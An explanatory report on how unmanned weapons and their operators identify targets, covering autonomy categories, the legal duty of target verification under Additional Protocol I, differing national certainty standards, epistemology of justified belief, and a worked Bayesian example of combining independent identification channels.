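# Cross-checking targets with independent sources, and what an unmanned weapon should do when its link fails

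## How an unmanned system and its operators identify a target

Target identification means establishing, before an attack, what an object is and whether it is what the attacker means to hit. An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew on board to look at the object directly. Evidence that the object is a target has to come from software that interprets the system's sensor data, from an operator who watches the images somewhere else, or from intelligence that other people collected. Each of these sources is a channel. The reason to use more than one is that one channel may reveal an error in another.

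The question matters now because jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, often cuts the connection between operator and weapon when the operator's confirmation is most needed. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems.

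Suppose an unmanned aircraft is patrolling a rural district and its camera shows a long, heavy vehicle beside a wood. The vehicle may be a mobile rocket launcher, which is essentially a lorry with a bank of launch tubes on its back, or it may be an ordinary lorry carrying pipes under a tarpaulin. The operator is far away. An intelligence report from that morning places a launcher somewhere in the district.

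### From detection to attack

Detection occurs when the aircraft's sensors register something that stands out from its surroundings, such as a vehicle-sized warm patch against cool ground. At this stage, the object could as easily be a tractor as a military vehicle.

Classification puts the object in a category. The aircraft's onboard classifier is software that does this by comparing sensor data with target profiles, which are stored descriptions of the kinds of object the system should look for. A profile can be very simple. Some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears, attack radars that match a preprogrammed radio-frequency signature. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists them among the autonomous weapons already in use. A parked vehicle emits no such signal, so its profile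 has to describe features such as outline, size and heat, and a lorry can share all of those with a launcher.

Tracking means following the same object from one image to the next. What has been learned about a vehicle applies only if the track has stayed on that vehicle. If a vehicle labeled "launcher" drives under trees and a similar one comes out on the far side, a track that switches to the second vehicle will transfer the label to it by mistake.

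Positive identification is the confirmation, just before an attack, that the particular object in view is a valid military objective. Classification alone can't establish this, since a correctly classified launcher might belong to the attacker's own side. The legal term for the duty to check is target verification.

Real systems reorder and repeat these steps. The ICRC lists them as search for or detect, identify, track, select and attack. Phalanx is a gun that ships carry against incoming missiles and aircraft. According to a US Navy description quoted by Saxon (2016) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and then assesses the kill, all without help. Sources also use the terms differently. For the ICRC, identifying a target is a step towards selecting it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*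 (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US forces, treats them as one act, defining target selection as the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

Target selection can happen at different points in the sequence. A commander can choose the target vehicle before launch, an operator can choose it on a screen, or software can choose it in flight. Most of the debate over autonomous weapons is about which of these happened.

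### The three channels and the data link

The onboard classifier observes the object directly, using sensor data that are a fraction of a second old. The data never leave the aircraft, so the classifier keeps working without a radio link. Its target profile, however, can be out of date. Engineers wrote the profile before the mission from what they then knew about launchers, and if the enemy has since mounted the tubes on a different chassis, the classifier cannot detect the change. Experts whom the ICRC consulted in 2018 raised a deeper concern about image recognition. According to the ICRC's summary, machines do not understand meaning or context and so make mistakes that a human never would. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a profile of a launcher's outline still contains no information about who is driving.

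The remote operator depends on the data link, the direct or satellite radio connection that carries pictures and status reports from the aircraft and commands back to it. The two directions can fail separately. If the pictures fail, the operator can still send orders, but without seeing what the aircraft sees. If commands no longer get through, the operator may watch the whole attack on screen and be unable to stop it. A link that still works may also be too poor for identification. A late, blocky picture may show a vehicle beside the wood but not whether it has tubes or pipes on its back. Link loss covers all of these failures, from severe degradation to complete silence.

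With a good link the operator sees the scene a few seconds late at most. The pictures usually come from the same sensors that feed the classifier, so the operator mainly adds a different reading of them. The operator may notice a farmyard next to the wood, men unloading something, or that the vehicle has stood there through two mealtimes. Often the software has already drawn a box around a possible target on the screen. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. In 50 of them automatic target recognition served only as an aid to human operators, who then decided whether to attack. That count dates from 2017 and must be well out of date.

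Intelligence reports draw on other sensors and other times, through sources such as reconnaissance flights, satellite images, intercepted conversations and informants. They can include facts that no picture of the vehicle shows, such as which unit it belongs to. Of the three channels, they also carry the oldest information. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the report no longer describes what is in front of the drones' cameras, even though it was accurate and recent by most standards.

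Intelligence needs the link only if it arrives after launch. Planners can build earlier reports into the mission, perhaps as coordinates or a search area, but updates and corrections have to be sent over the link. If an analyst realises at noon that a vehicle identified that morning as a launcher is actually a lorry, an aircraft out of contact will continue with the morning's mission.

The three channels also provide somewhat different information about the vehicle beside the wood. The classifier's output indicates what kind of thing it is. The morning report covers the district, and would be just as true if the launcher were ten kilometres away. Only the operator can look at this vehicle and draw on whatever else they know, but the operator is also the only channel lost entirely when the link fails.

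### Degrees of autonomy

How much that loss matters depends on what the weapon can do without the operator. The Department of Defense distinguishes several cases.

A remotely operated platform is under the active control of an operator who is not on it. With the simplest remotely operated weapons, the operator looks at the picture, makes the decision and fires.

The Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Before the operator chooses, the weapon may find and track candidates and point them out. Afterward, it may rank the chosen targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Cruise missiles fit this definition because, as Saxon writes, they fly great distances to hit targets that a human chain of command has already identified and approved.

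Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised systems are a subset that also need no approval before engaging, but they are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The ICRC makes a single distinction where the Department makes several. It calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a weapon responds to whatever in its surroundings matches a general target profile, so the user does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. With other weapons, the user decides the target, time and place at launch or activation, even if the weapon then takes a while to arrive. The ICRC's definition therefore covers both the supervised and unsupervised kinds of autonomous weapon, but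 not a missile on its way to a preselected target.

For the vehicle beside the wood, the differences come out like this:

| Weapon | Who decides that this vehicle is the target | Is the data link needed at the moment of attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | The operator, on screen, just before firing | Yes |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks out this vehicle before the weapon attacks it | Not once the operator has chosen |
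| Operator-supervised autonomous | The software, unless the operator calls it off | Only for calling it off |
| Autonomous without supervision | The software; the last human decision was to send the weapon to the district | No |

The hardest distinction is between preselected targets and all others. The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean something like a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, not a general class or a particular model of vehicle. So an order to attack "the launcher that reconnaissance found at this farm" preselects a target, but an order to attack "any launcher in the district" does not. Just Security says the Department's examples could suggest that broad classes are excluded, but the Department excludes them outright. The article does raise a hard case that nobody has settled. If a swarm is sent against a tank formation and the tanks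 scatter, it is unclear whether having been part of the formation is enough to let the swarm hunt them down one by one.

Some semi-autonomous weapons rely on procedure to address this problem. A "fire and forget" missile may lock on to its target only after launch, when its seeker switches on and it attacks what the seeker finds. The Department still counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view at that point. A human has chosen the targets, but nothing on board checks that the object in view is one of them.

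The same machine can also fall into different categories depending on how people use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which could plausibly count as autonomous weapons on capability alone. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", a supervisor who can intervene. Yet in 2023 its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every target, which puts a human "in the loop" and makes the weapon semi-autonomous. Manufacturers' accounts call for some caution. Israel Aerospace Industries told Saxon that a human is always in the loop when its weapons acquire targets, but its promotional material for the Harpy, a loitering weapon that hunts radars, described a system that detects, attacks and destroys them autonomously. Saxon concludes that launching the Harpy is the last decision a human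 makes. He also thinks that the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is ceasing to matter. That seems too strong for the purposes of this report, since it matters a good deal to a lorry driver whether a person ever chose that lorry as a target.

The US definitions may change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement text appears to be public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April and also unpublished, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that the Department's AI does not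 select or strike targets autonomously.

A weapon can change category in mid-flight if it loses its data link. According to the ICRC, supervision requires an operator who understands the situation, enough time to intervene, and either a communication link or physical controls. A ship's crew has its Phalanx within reach, whereas the operator of a distant aircraft has only the link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after the connection dropped, but the operator had already selected that target. Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U as a munition that can find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. A supervised autonomous aircraft that loses its link over the wood is in the same position as the V2U until contact returns, unless its designers have set it to do something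 else.

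## What makes a belief about a target justified

Before anyone attacks the vehicle beside the wood, the law requires a check on what it is. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify ..." are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects, that they have no special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the same duty exists in customary international law, which binds states that are not party to the treaty.

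An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature. A lorry normally doesn't qualify, but one carrying rockets to the launcher may qualify by its use.

### The four parts of verification

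The article involves four separate tasks, although its wording suggests a single act of checking, according to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The tasks are gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three tasks were about (individuation).

For the vehicle beside the wood, gathering information means collecting the classifier's output, the operator's view, the morning's intelligence report and any other available information, such as a second pass from a different angle. It also covers the wider situation, because the advantage of destroying a launcher depends on what is happening around it. A 1973 commentary on the draft treaty listed reconnaissance on land and from the air, by people or by technical means. The commentary treated attack as barred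 if there was no information at all about the existence or whereabouts of a military objective.

An attacker assesses reliability by examining the sources of information about a vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. This includes asking how often the classifier mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, who told the analyst about the launcher, and whether the enemy could have planted the story. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions. Sari finds that the treaty's rules on doubt also assume such an assessment, since an attacker can't be in doubt, or free of it, without judging how much confidence the information deserves.

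Legal characterisation means deciding whether the vehicle is a lawful target, assuming the facts about it are right. This is usually easy for an enemy launcher. It is harder for a lorry, whose status may depend on its cargo and destination. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), identifying objects that become military objectives through purpose or use depends on subtle contextual cues, which generalised target profiles handle badly.

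Sari uses a launcher and a lorry to explain individuation. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish whether an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher. Suppose an analyst correctly establishes at ten o'clock that the vehicle beside a wood is a launcher. At eleven it drives away, and a lorry of about the same length parks in the same place. An attack there at noon would rest on carefully gathered information, a sound assessment and a correct legal characterisation, but all three would concern the launcher rather than the lorry. To prevent the equivalent error with people, Norway's military manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them.

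The morning report alone does not complete this last task, because it places a launcher only somewhere in the district. An international tribunal considered a similar claim in the *Strugar* case, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The defence could not rely on a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

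Positive identification is the military procedure closest to individuation. In Sari's account, it completes the duty because it connects the target in the intelligence file to the object in view. However, Sari cites Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source can sometimes support a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target.

Under the British manual, the duty applies to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Switzerland and Austria wanted to limit it to the higher levels of command at the conference that drafted the Protocol, but that view has not prevailed. For the vehicle beside the wood, the duty could fall on the mission planner, the commander who approves the attack and the operator at the screen. With an autonomous weapon, software does part of the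 work, and lawyers disagree about whether the people involved can complete their own part before launch.

### A duty to try, up to the moment of attack

An early draft of the Protocol said attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military objectives. The British delegation thought this unrealistic. Belgium distinguished an obligation to use certain means from an obligation to achieve a result, and the conference chose the former. An attacker who fires without checking therefore breaks the rule even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher, but does not break it by mistakenly hitting a lorry after doing everything feasible to check.

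"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Commanders may weigh the danger a closer look poses to their own troops and the other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. A force with a second drone five minutes away therefore has to do more to check the same vehicle than a force with only one drone.

How much checking is required also depends on how much time there is. In an example from the Danish Defence military manual, a patrol comes under fire from a house and shoots back at once. The patrol has to establish that the fire is aimed at it, where the fire is coming from, and that no disproportionate harm to civilians is visible. Once the shooting stops, the platoon commander considers calling in an aircraft to destroy the house. There is now time to think, so the commander has to do more to find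 out who is inside.

Sari writes that the feasibility of checking a target affects how certain an attacker must be, as well as how much effort the attacker must put into checking. The Danish manual is stricter. It requires troops to reach the required degree of certainty in all circumstances, to accept whatever danger that takes, and not to attack if even further checks would leave them short of it. The difference matters when an aircraft loses its data link. On the Danish reading, the operator need not examine pictures that cannot arrive, but still may not attack on weaker evidence. That seems the better reading, because if every lost source of evidence lowered the standard, jamming would make it legally easier to attack a vehicle that had become harder to identify.

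Verification also has to stay current until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a target's inclusion on an approved list is not sufficient verification. Danish forces should check again when there has been considerable activity at the target or some time has passed. Both conditions matter especially for a launcher, since its crew will usually move it soon after firing.

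### How certain is certain enough

A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian under Article 50(1) of the Protocol. An object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, counts as civilian under Article 52(3) if there is doubt about whether it is being used for military action.

The second rule may not cover a lorry. The Danish manual excludes infrastructure such as bridges, as well as objects that armies and civilians use about equally, which might well include lorries. If so, the commander would have to decide as a reasonable professional would, without a presumption either way. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think doubt can still rule out an attack on such objects, especially if their status depends on how someone is using them. The first rule applies to the driver in any case, because the driver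 is a person. In Danish practice, the presumption also matters when a commander counts the civilians an attack might harm.

Neither rule specifies how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss found from the record of the drafting conference that the delegates left this open. Nearly everyone agrees that an attack must not rest on speculation, but beyond that, countries' standards differ. Sari compares several of them. To apply them to one case, suppose that after every feasible check, there is a 70% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. The standards don't include percentages, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

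| Source | Standard | A vehicle that is 70% likely to be a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The doubt must be "substantial" before the target gets the benefit of it | Depends on whether a 30% chance of a lorry is substantial |
| Norway | More likely than not to be a lawful target | Attack allowed |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Attack probably not allowed |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief in good faith, resting on more than speculation | Attack allowed if the commander honestly believes it is a launcher |
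| ICRC Commentary on the Protocol | Even "slight doubt" calls for more information | Look again |

These standards differ in what they measure. Norway's concerns the balance of probability, while the American one partly concerns the commander's state of mind. The British wording, as Schmitt and Schauss quote it, concerns the status of individuals, so applying it to a vehicle goes slightly beyond the text. Britain adds that the rule of doubt doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops, which gives more room to attack than "substantial doubt" alone would suggest.

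The Commentary's "slight doubt" standard is about when to ask for more information. Critics call it unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Schmitt and a co-author made this point about insurgencies, where fighters hide among civilians and some slight doubt almost always remains. The criticism is persuasive if the standard means that nobody may attack while any doubt exists. But if a vehicle has a 30% chance of being a lorry, it is realistic to ask for another look when one is available.

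### Several kinds of information

Requiring a level of certainty leaves open how an attacker should reach it. The Danish manual states that international law sets no specific requirement for the number of reports or types of intelligence. The manual still requires Danish forces' intelligence to be reliable, up to date and substantiated. "Substantiated" means that, as far as possible, the intelligence consists of several types of information, "preferably, independent of each other". Commanders must also consider whether the information is coherent, where it has gaps and how to interpret any contradictions.

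In one of the manual's examples, a duty officer watches slightly grainy drone pictures of three people in a remote area who seem to be installing mortars. Attackers have often fired mortars at the Danish camp from the same area. The unit that deals with local civilians knows of no activity there that could look similar. That morning's briefing included a report that small groups of insurgents planned mortar attacks on Danish camps that day. The officer could learn more with further reconnaissance, but the opportunity to attack would pass, and the manual approves the attack.

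The pictures alone would not have been enough, because three people carrying tubes might be mending a water pipe. The local history makes mortars more plausible, and the civilian-affairs unit's knowledge rules out some innocent explanations. The briefing adds a reason to expect an attack that day. Each piece of information covers a weakness in another, which is the purpose of the manual's preference for several types.

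The pieces of evidence may be less independent than they look. An officer who heard at the morning briefing that insurgents were planning a mortar attack may see mortars more readily in a grainy picture. If the briefing was partly an inference from the area's history, the commander has also counted that history twice. "Preferably" is a weak word for independence when the whole example relies on it, although making independence compulsory would sometimes prevent a commander from acting on one excellent source.

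A Danish commander would want more evidence about the vehicle beside the wood than a high score from the classifier. The operator's view would help, and so would a report on this vehicle rather than the district. Even a farmer's complaint about soldiers parking beside his wood might be more useful than a second image from the same camera.

### Should the standard move with the stakes?

Schmitt and Schauss, both military lawyers by profession or training, reject a fixed threshold of certainty. They argue that it doesn't reflect how commanders choose targets and fails to balance military necessity and humanity as the law is meant to. They set out the considerations in formulas but warn against using them for mechanical calculation, and they leave the "reasonable" commander to decide when there is enough certainty. Sari also thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty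 needed depends on the military advantage and the risk from misidentification.

The basic argument is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Let *V* be the value of destroying a launcher and *H* the harm of destroying a pipe lorry and killing its driver. Leaving aside harm to anyone nearby, which a separate rule on proportionality governs, the expected benefit of an attack exceeds the expected harm when

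*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*).

If the harm of hitting a lorry (*H*) equals the value of hitting a launcher (*V*), the threshold is 50%, which is also Norway's standard. If *H* is four times *V*, the threshold rises to 80%. A fixed standard would require the same certainty in both cases, which seems hard to defend if there is time to tell the cases apart.

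The same calculation can set the standard too low if the standard varies freely with the stakes. Suppose the launcher, if it is one, is about to fire on a crowded town, and *V* is nine times *H*. The threshold falls to 10%. The commander could then attack a vehicle that was 90% likely to be a lorry, because sparing a launcher would be so much worse than destroying a lorry. Few people would say that the commander had verified a military objective. Under the law, the commander must determine what the object is before considering whether attacking it would be worthwhile.

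Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, avoids this result by requiring an attacker to have at least a reasonable belief that a person is a combatant. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. If a single blurred frame looks more like a launcher than a lorry, the right response might still be to suspend judgment, because one such frame is so little evidence. Above this minimum, the required certainty varies with the risk of killing civilians by mistake and the risk of sparing lawful targets by mistake. A reasonable belief may be enough to attack an insurgent leader if waiting is not feasible, but an attack on someone who does only minor administrative work for an armed group might require near-certainty.

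Geoffrey Corn ties the standard to the type of target, using levels of proof borrowed from the US constitutional rules on searches. Attacking military equipment requires only "reasonable suspicion", attacking objects normally used by civilians requires "probable cause", and attacking civilians who are taking part in the fighting requires a preponderance of the evidence. This works well enough when the type of target is clear, but it doesn't help with the vehicle beside the wood. The lowest standard applies only if the vehicle is military equipment, which is what the commander is trying to find out.

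A fixed standard also has practical advantages. Soldiers can learn it, investigators can apply it afterwards, and it is harder to manipulate. Under a variable standard, a commander who wants to attack can make weak evidence look sufficient by exaggerating the target's value. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq adopted positive identification, which they defined as "reasonable certainty", and for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, US policy in 2013 required "near certainty". Schmitt and Schauss treat such standards as policies that often demand more than the law does, and complain that the word "positive" misleads soldiers into expecting a fixed legal threshold. They may be right about the law, but the fact that forces chose a single phrase to instruct thousands of people suggests that a fixed standard is more workable.

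With an autonomous weapon, someone may have to set the threshold before the weapon meets its target. Sari describes how operators of a radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy fix in advance the level of certainty at which it will attack. A commander who sees a farmyard next to the vehicle can raise the standard. Software can do that only if someone foresaw farmyards and gave it a way to recognise them. Haque combines a minimum level of certainty with a standard that rises with the stakes, which is probably the most defensible of these positions for human decisions. For software, it would mean setting the threshold for the worst plausible surroundings, and some launchers would escape attack as a result.

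### Luck, reasonable mistakes and unexplained success

So far, "justified" has meant good enough for the law, but philosophers use the word in a related sense. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies epistemology, the study of knowledge, to autonomous weapons. On the traditional account, someone knows a thing if they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it. It matters in targeting that a belief can be justified without being true, and vice versa.

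A belief can be true without being justified. Suppose an operator decides that a vehicle is a launcher because it is long and green, and it is one. By the same reasoning, the operator would have killed the driver of a long green lorry. Devitt gives an example in the opposite direction, in which a soldier concludes that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The person is a civilian, but the organisation also treats fighters, so the soldier was right by accident.

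Even a careful person's belief can be true by luck. The philosopher Edmund Gettier pointed out in 1963 that a belief can be justified and true without seeming to be knowledge. In Devitt's version, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building that is a lawful target. Her data feed, which has always been reliable, shows people walking in front of the building. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. Her belief that people are there is true and she has good reason for it, but she would have held it even if the street had been empty.

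An enemy could similarly plant a report of a launcher beside the wood to provoke an attack on a civilian lorry, unaware that one of its own launcher crews has just parked there. If the attacker made every feasible check on the report, destroying the launcher is probably lawful. But the source is still compromised, and the next attack based on it may hit a lorry. Robert Nozick's remedy for such cases, which Devitt also describes, is to ask whether the belief would have changed if the facts had been different. Here, that means asking whether anyone would have noticed if the vehicle had been a lorry.

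A false belief can also be justified. Suppose the classifier labels a vehicle a launcher, the operator sees what look like tubes, and a recent report puts a launcher at that spot. There is no time for another pass. After the attack, the wreckage shows that the vehicle was a lorry carrying pipes. This is a reasonable mistake, and under a duty of conduct it isn't a failure to verify. In the *Karadžić* case, the appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action.

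"The information available" must include what the attacker could have gathered with the means at hand. Otherwise, knowing less would make an attack easier to justify. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly. An attacker who left a camera off is therefore not excused for missing what it would have shown.

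Devitt expects autonomous weapons to face a much stricter test than human operators, because a fault in one may be present in hundreds or thousands of copies. A tired operator who mistakes pipes for tubes makes one mistake, but if a classifier does it, every aircraft running the same software may do so under the same conditions. The first attack could be a reasonable mistake, but once commanders know about the fault, it is no longer reasonable to attack again based on the same output in the same conditions.

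A classifier that is nearly always right, although nobody can explain how, is a less clear case. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, a classifier that performed well in trials can justify a belief about the vehicle even if no engineer can trace how it reached its result. People trust a thermometer without understanding it because others have checked its readings, and Devitt argues that they can test and trust opaque software in much the same way.

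The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It is especially concerned about machine learning that can change how a weapon functions after activation. If users can't predict what a weapon will do, they don't control its effects, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

The two positions are closer than they first appear if a long record of testing lets users predict what the weapon will do. That depends largely on whether the tests resemble the battlefield. A classifier may have an excellent record on launchers in open desert and a poor one on pipe lorries half under trees, and an average over all the tests would hide the difference. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The same belief comes from many processes at once ("classifying vehicles", "classifying long vehicles under trees"),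 and some are more reliable than others. An explanation of how the classifier works would help users judge which record applies. Without one, they need tests that closely match the actual conditions, but an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that nobody tested.

### Devitt's two standards for one weapon

Devitt's own proposal starts from the weaknesses of treating belief as all or nothing. In Bayesian epistemology, a belief has a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that should change as evidence arrives. A system that works this way can act sensibly while uncertain. Devitt imagines a driverless supply vehicle that predicts the movements of people and objects around it, compares possible routes and keeps revising its plan. The vehicle can act without knowing that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, as long as its belief is good enough to act on given the low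 risk.

Devitt applies virtue epistemology, particularly the philosopher Ernest Sosa's, to the use of force. Sosa evaluates a belief much like an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from skill, and apt if it is accurate because of that skill. If a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and into the bullseye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge" because it needs no reflection. "Reflective knowledge" also requires understanding how the belief came about and how it fits with one's other beliefs.

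Devitt combines the two approaches in an imaginary drone. For low-risk actions, such as navigation or an initial classification of its camera images, the drone acts on credences despite uncertainty. Before a lethal attack, it needs reflective knowledge, with further checks within its own systems and "appropriate human input and control". The drone above the wood could follow the vehicle on a fairly low credence that it was a launcher. Before attacking it, the drone and its operators would need to be right through skill and to have examined how they reached their conclusion.

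This is appealing because it puts the effort where mistakes are worst, as Haque's standard does. But using knowledge as a condition for firing has a serious problem. A belief must be true to count as knowledge, and nobody can check its truth separately from the evidence. A careful, justified belief that a vehicle is a launcher looks the same to whoever holds it even if the vehicle is a lorry. So nobody can directly follow an instruction to fire only when they know. The instruction would also make every reasonable mistake a violation, even one that no feasible check would have caught, and the law deliberately does not go that far.

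Devitt could reply that the standard is for designers and reviewers. They can't guarantee that a belief about a target will be true on any particular day, but they can require skills that have proved reliable in similar conditions and a second examination before an attack. This reply is sensible, but it gives up some of what made the proposal distinctive, because "knowledge" in practice becomes a high required credence plus a set of checks. Someone still has to decide how high the credence must be and which checks to require.

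The value of the checks depends on the information they use. Devitt suggests that a future weapon might achieve reflective knowledge through layers of probabilistic models, with general principles in the higher layers and particular experiences in the lower ones. Extra layers may catch a result that makes no sense, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake. But if the layers all rely on the same picture of something long under a tarpaulin, they can't reveal that the load is pipes. Devitt's example of the combined approach is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which corrects its course by comparing the ground below with stored maps. This illustrates acting under uncertainty well, but a human chose the missile's target, so it doesn't show that a machine can meet the higher standard.

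Devitt briefly considers a drone that normally uses all three channels but loses its communications. Devitt thinks the drone's camera and internal processing might no longer justify its beliefs well enough for them to count as knowledge, and that the drone may have to withdraw.

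## How agreement between independent channels strengthens a belief

Devitt's drone loses two of its three channels when its communications fail. How much justification it loses depends on how much each of those channels was adding. We can calculate this with probability theory, using two error rates for each channel and an estimate of how common launchers are among the vehicles the drone might meet.

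### How much a "yes" is worth

Suppose that each channel gives a yes or a no on whether a vehicle is a launcher. A channel's hit rate is how often it gives a yes when the vehicle is a launcher, and its false alarm rate is how often it gives a yes when the vehicle is something else. Judging a channel requires both rates, because a classifier that labelled every vehicle a launcher would have a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

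The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the evidence better than its negation does. If a classifier answers yes for 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, its likelihood ratio is 18, because a yes is 18 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle. A channel with a ratio of 1 answers yes equally often for both, so its answers don't help tell them apart.

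When false alarms are already rare, reducing them further raises the ratio far more than catching extra launchers does. Raising this classifier's hit rate from 90% to 99% lifts the ratio only from 18 to 19.8, but cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 1% lifts it to 90. Engineers who want a yes from the classifier to be stronger evidence should therefore focus on the lorries it mistakes for launchers.

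A ratio of 18 does not mean that the odds are 18 to 1 in favour of a launcher. The ratio shows only how far the odds should move from wherever they started. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, from before the channels answer, by the likelihood ratio of each channel to get the posterior odds:

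posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for channel 1 × ratio for channel 2 × ratio for channel 3

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the channels are conditionally independent, meaning that, for a vehicle of a given kind, an error in one channel doesn't make an error in another more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* multiplies the likelihoods of separate observations under the same condition. The channels' answers can still match most of the time, since good channels respond to the same vehicle. But the operator must be no more likely to misidentify a lorry the classifier got wrong than to misidentify any other lorry.

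Real channels often fail this test, for reasons given in the next section. NATO's *STANAG 4162* (2009), a standard for combining identification data, has a chapter on dependencies. NATO has since replaced that edition with a newer one.

### Three answers about one vehicle

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in 20 of the long, heavy vehicles in the district is a launcher. The classifier, the operator and an intelligence source each identify the vehicle beside the wood as a launcher.

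The third channel has to be a new intelligence report about this particular vehicle. The morning's report about the district already contributed to the estimate that as many as one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, so using it again would count it twice.

| Channel that gives a yes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
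| Onboard classifier | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 18 to 19 | 48.6% |
| Remote operator | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 162 to 19 | 89.5% |
| Intelligence report | 0.70 | 0.07 | 10 | 1,620 to 19 | 98.8% |

The classifier detects nine launchers in ten and raises a false alarm for only one other vehicle in 20, yet a vehicle it flags is still slightly more likely to be something else, because launchers are rare. Among 1,000 vehicles, 50 are launchers and 950 are not. The classifier flags 45 of the launchers and about 47 of the others.

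The operator then confirms about 40 launchers and five other vehicles from those 92 or so. The intelligence source confirms 28 of those launchers and an average of a third of a vehicle from the other five. Because the three channels' errors are unrelated, all three are wrong about the same lorry in only about one case in 2,900.

No single channel could have raised the belief above 50%. Starting from 5%, a yes from the operator alone gives 32%, and one from intelligence alone gives 34%. Averaging the three results gives 38%, which is lower than the result from the classifier alone. Averaging suits estimates based on the same evidence, but it is the wrong method when each channel contributes evidence that the others lack.

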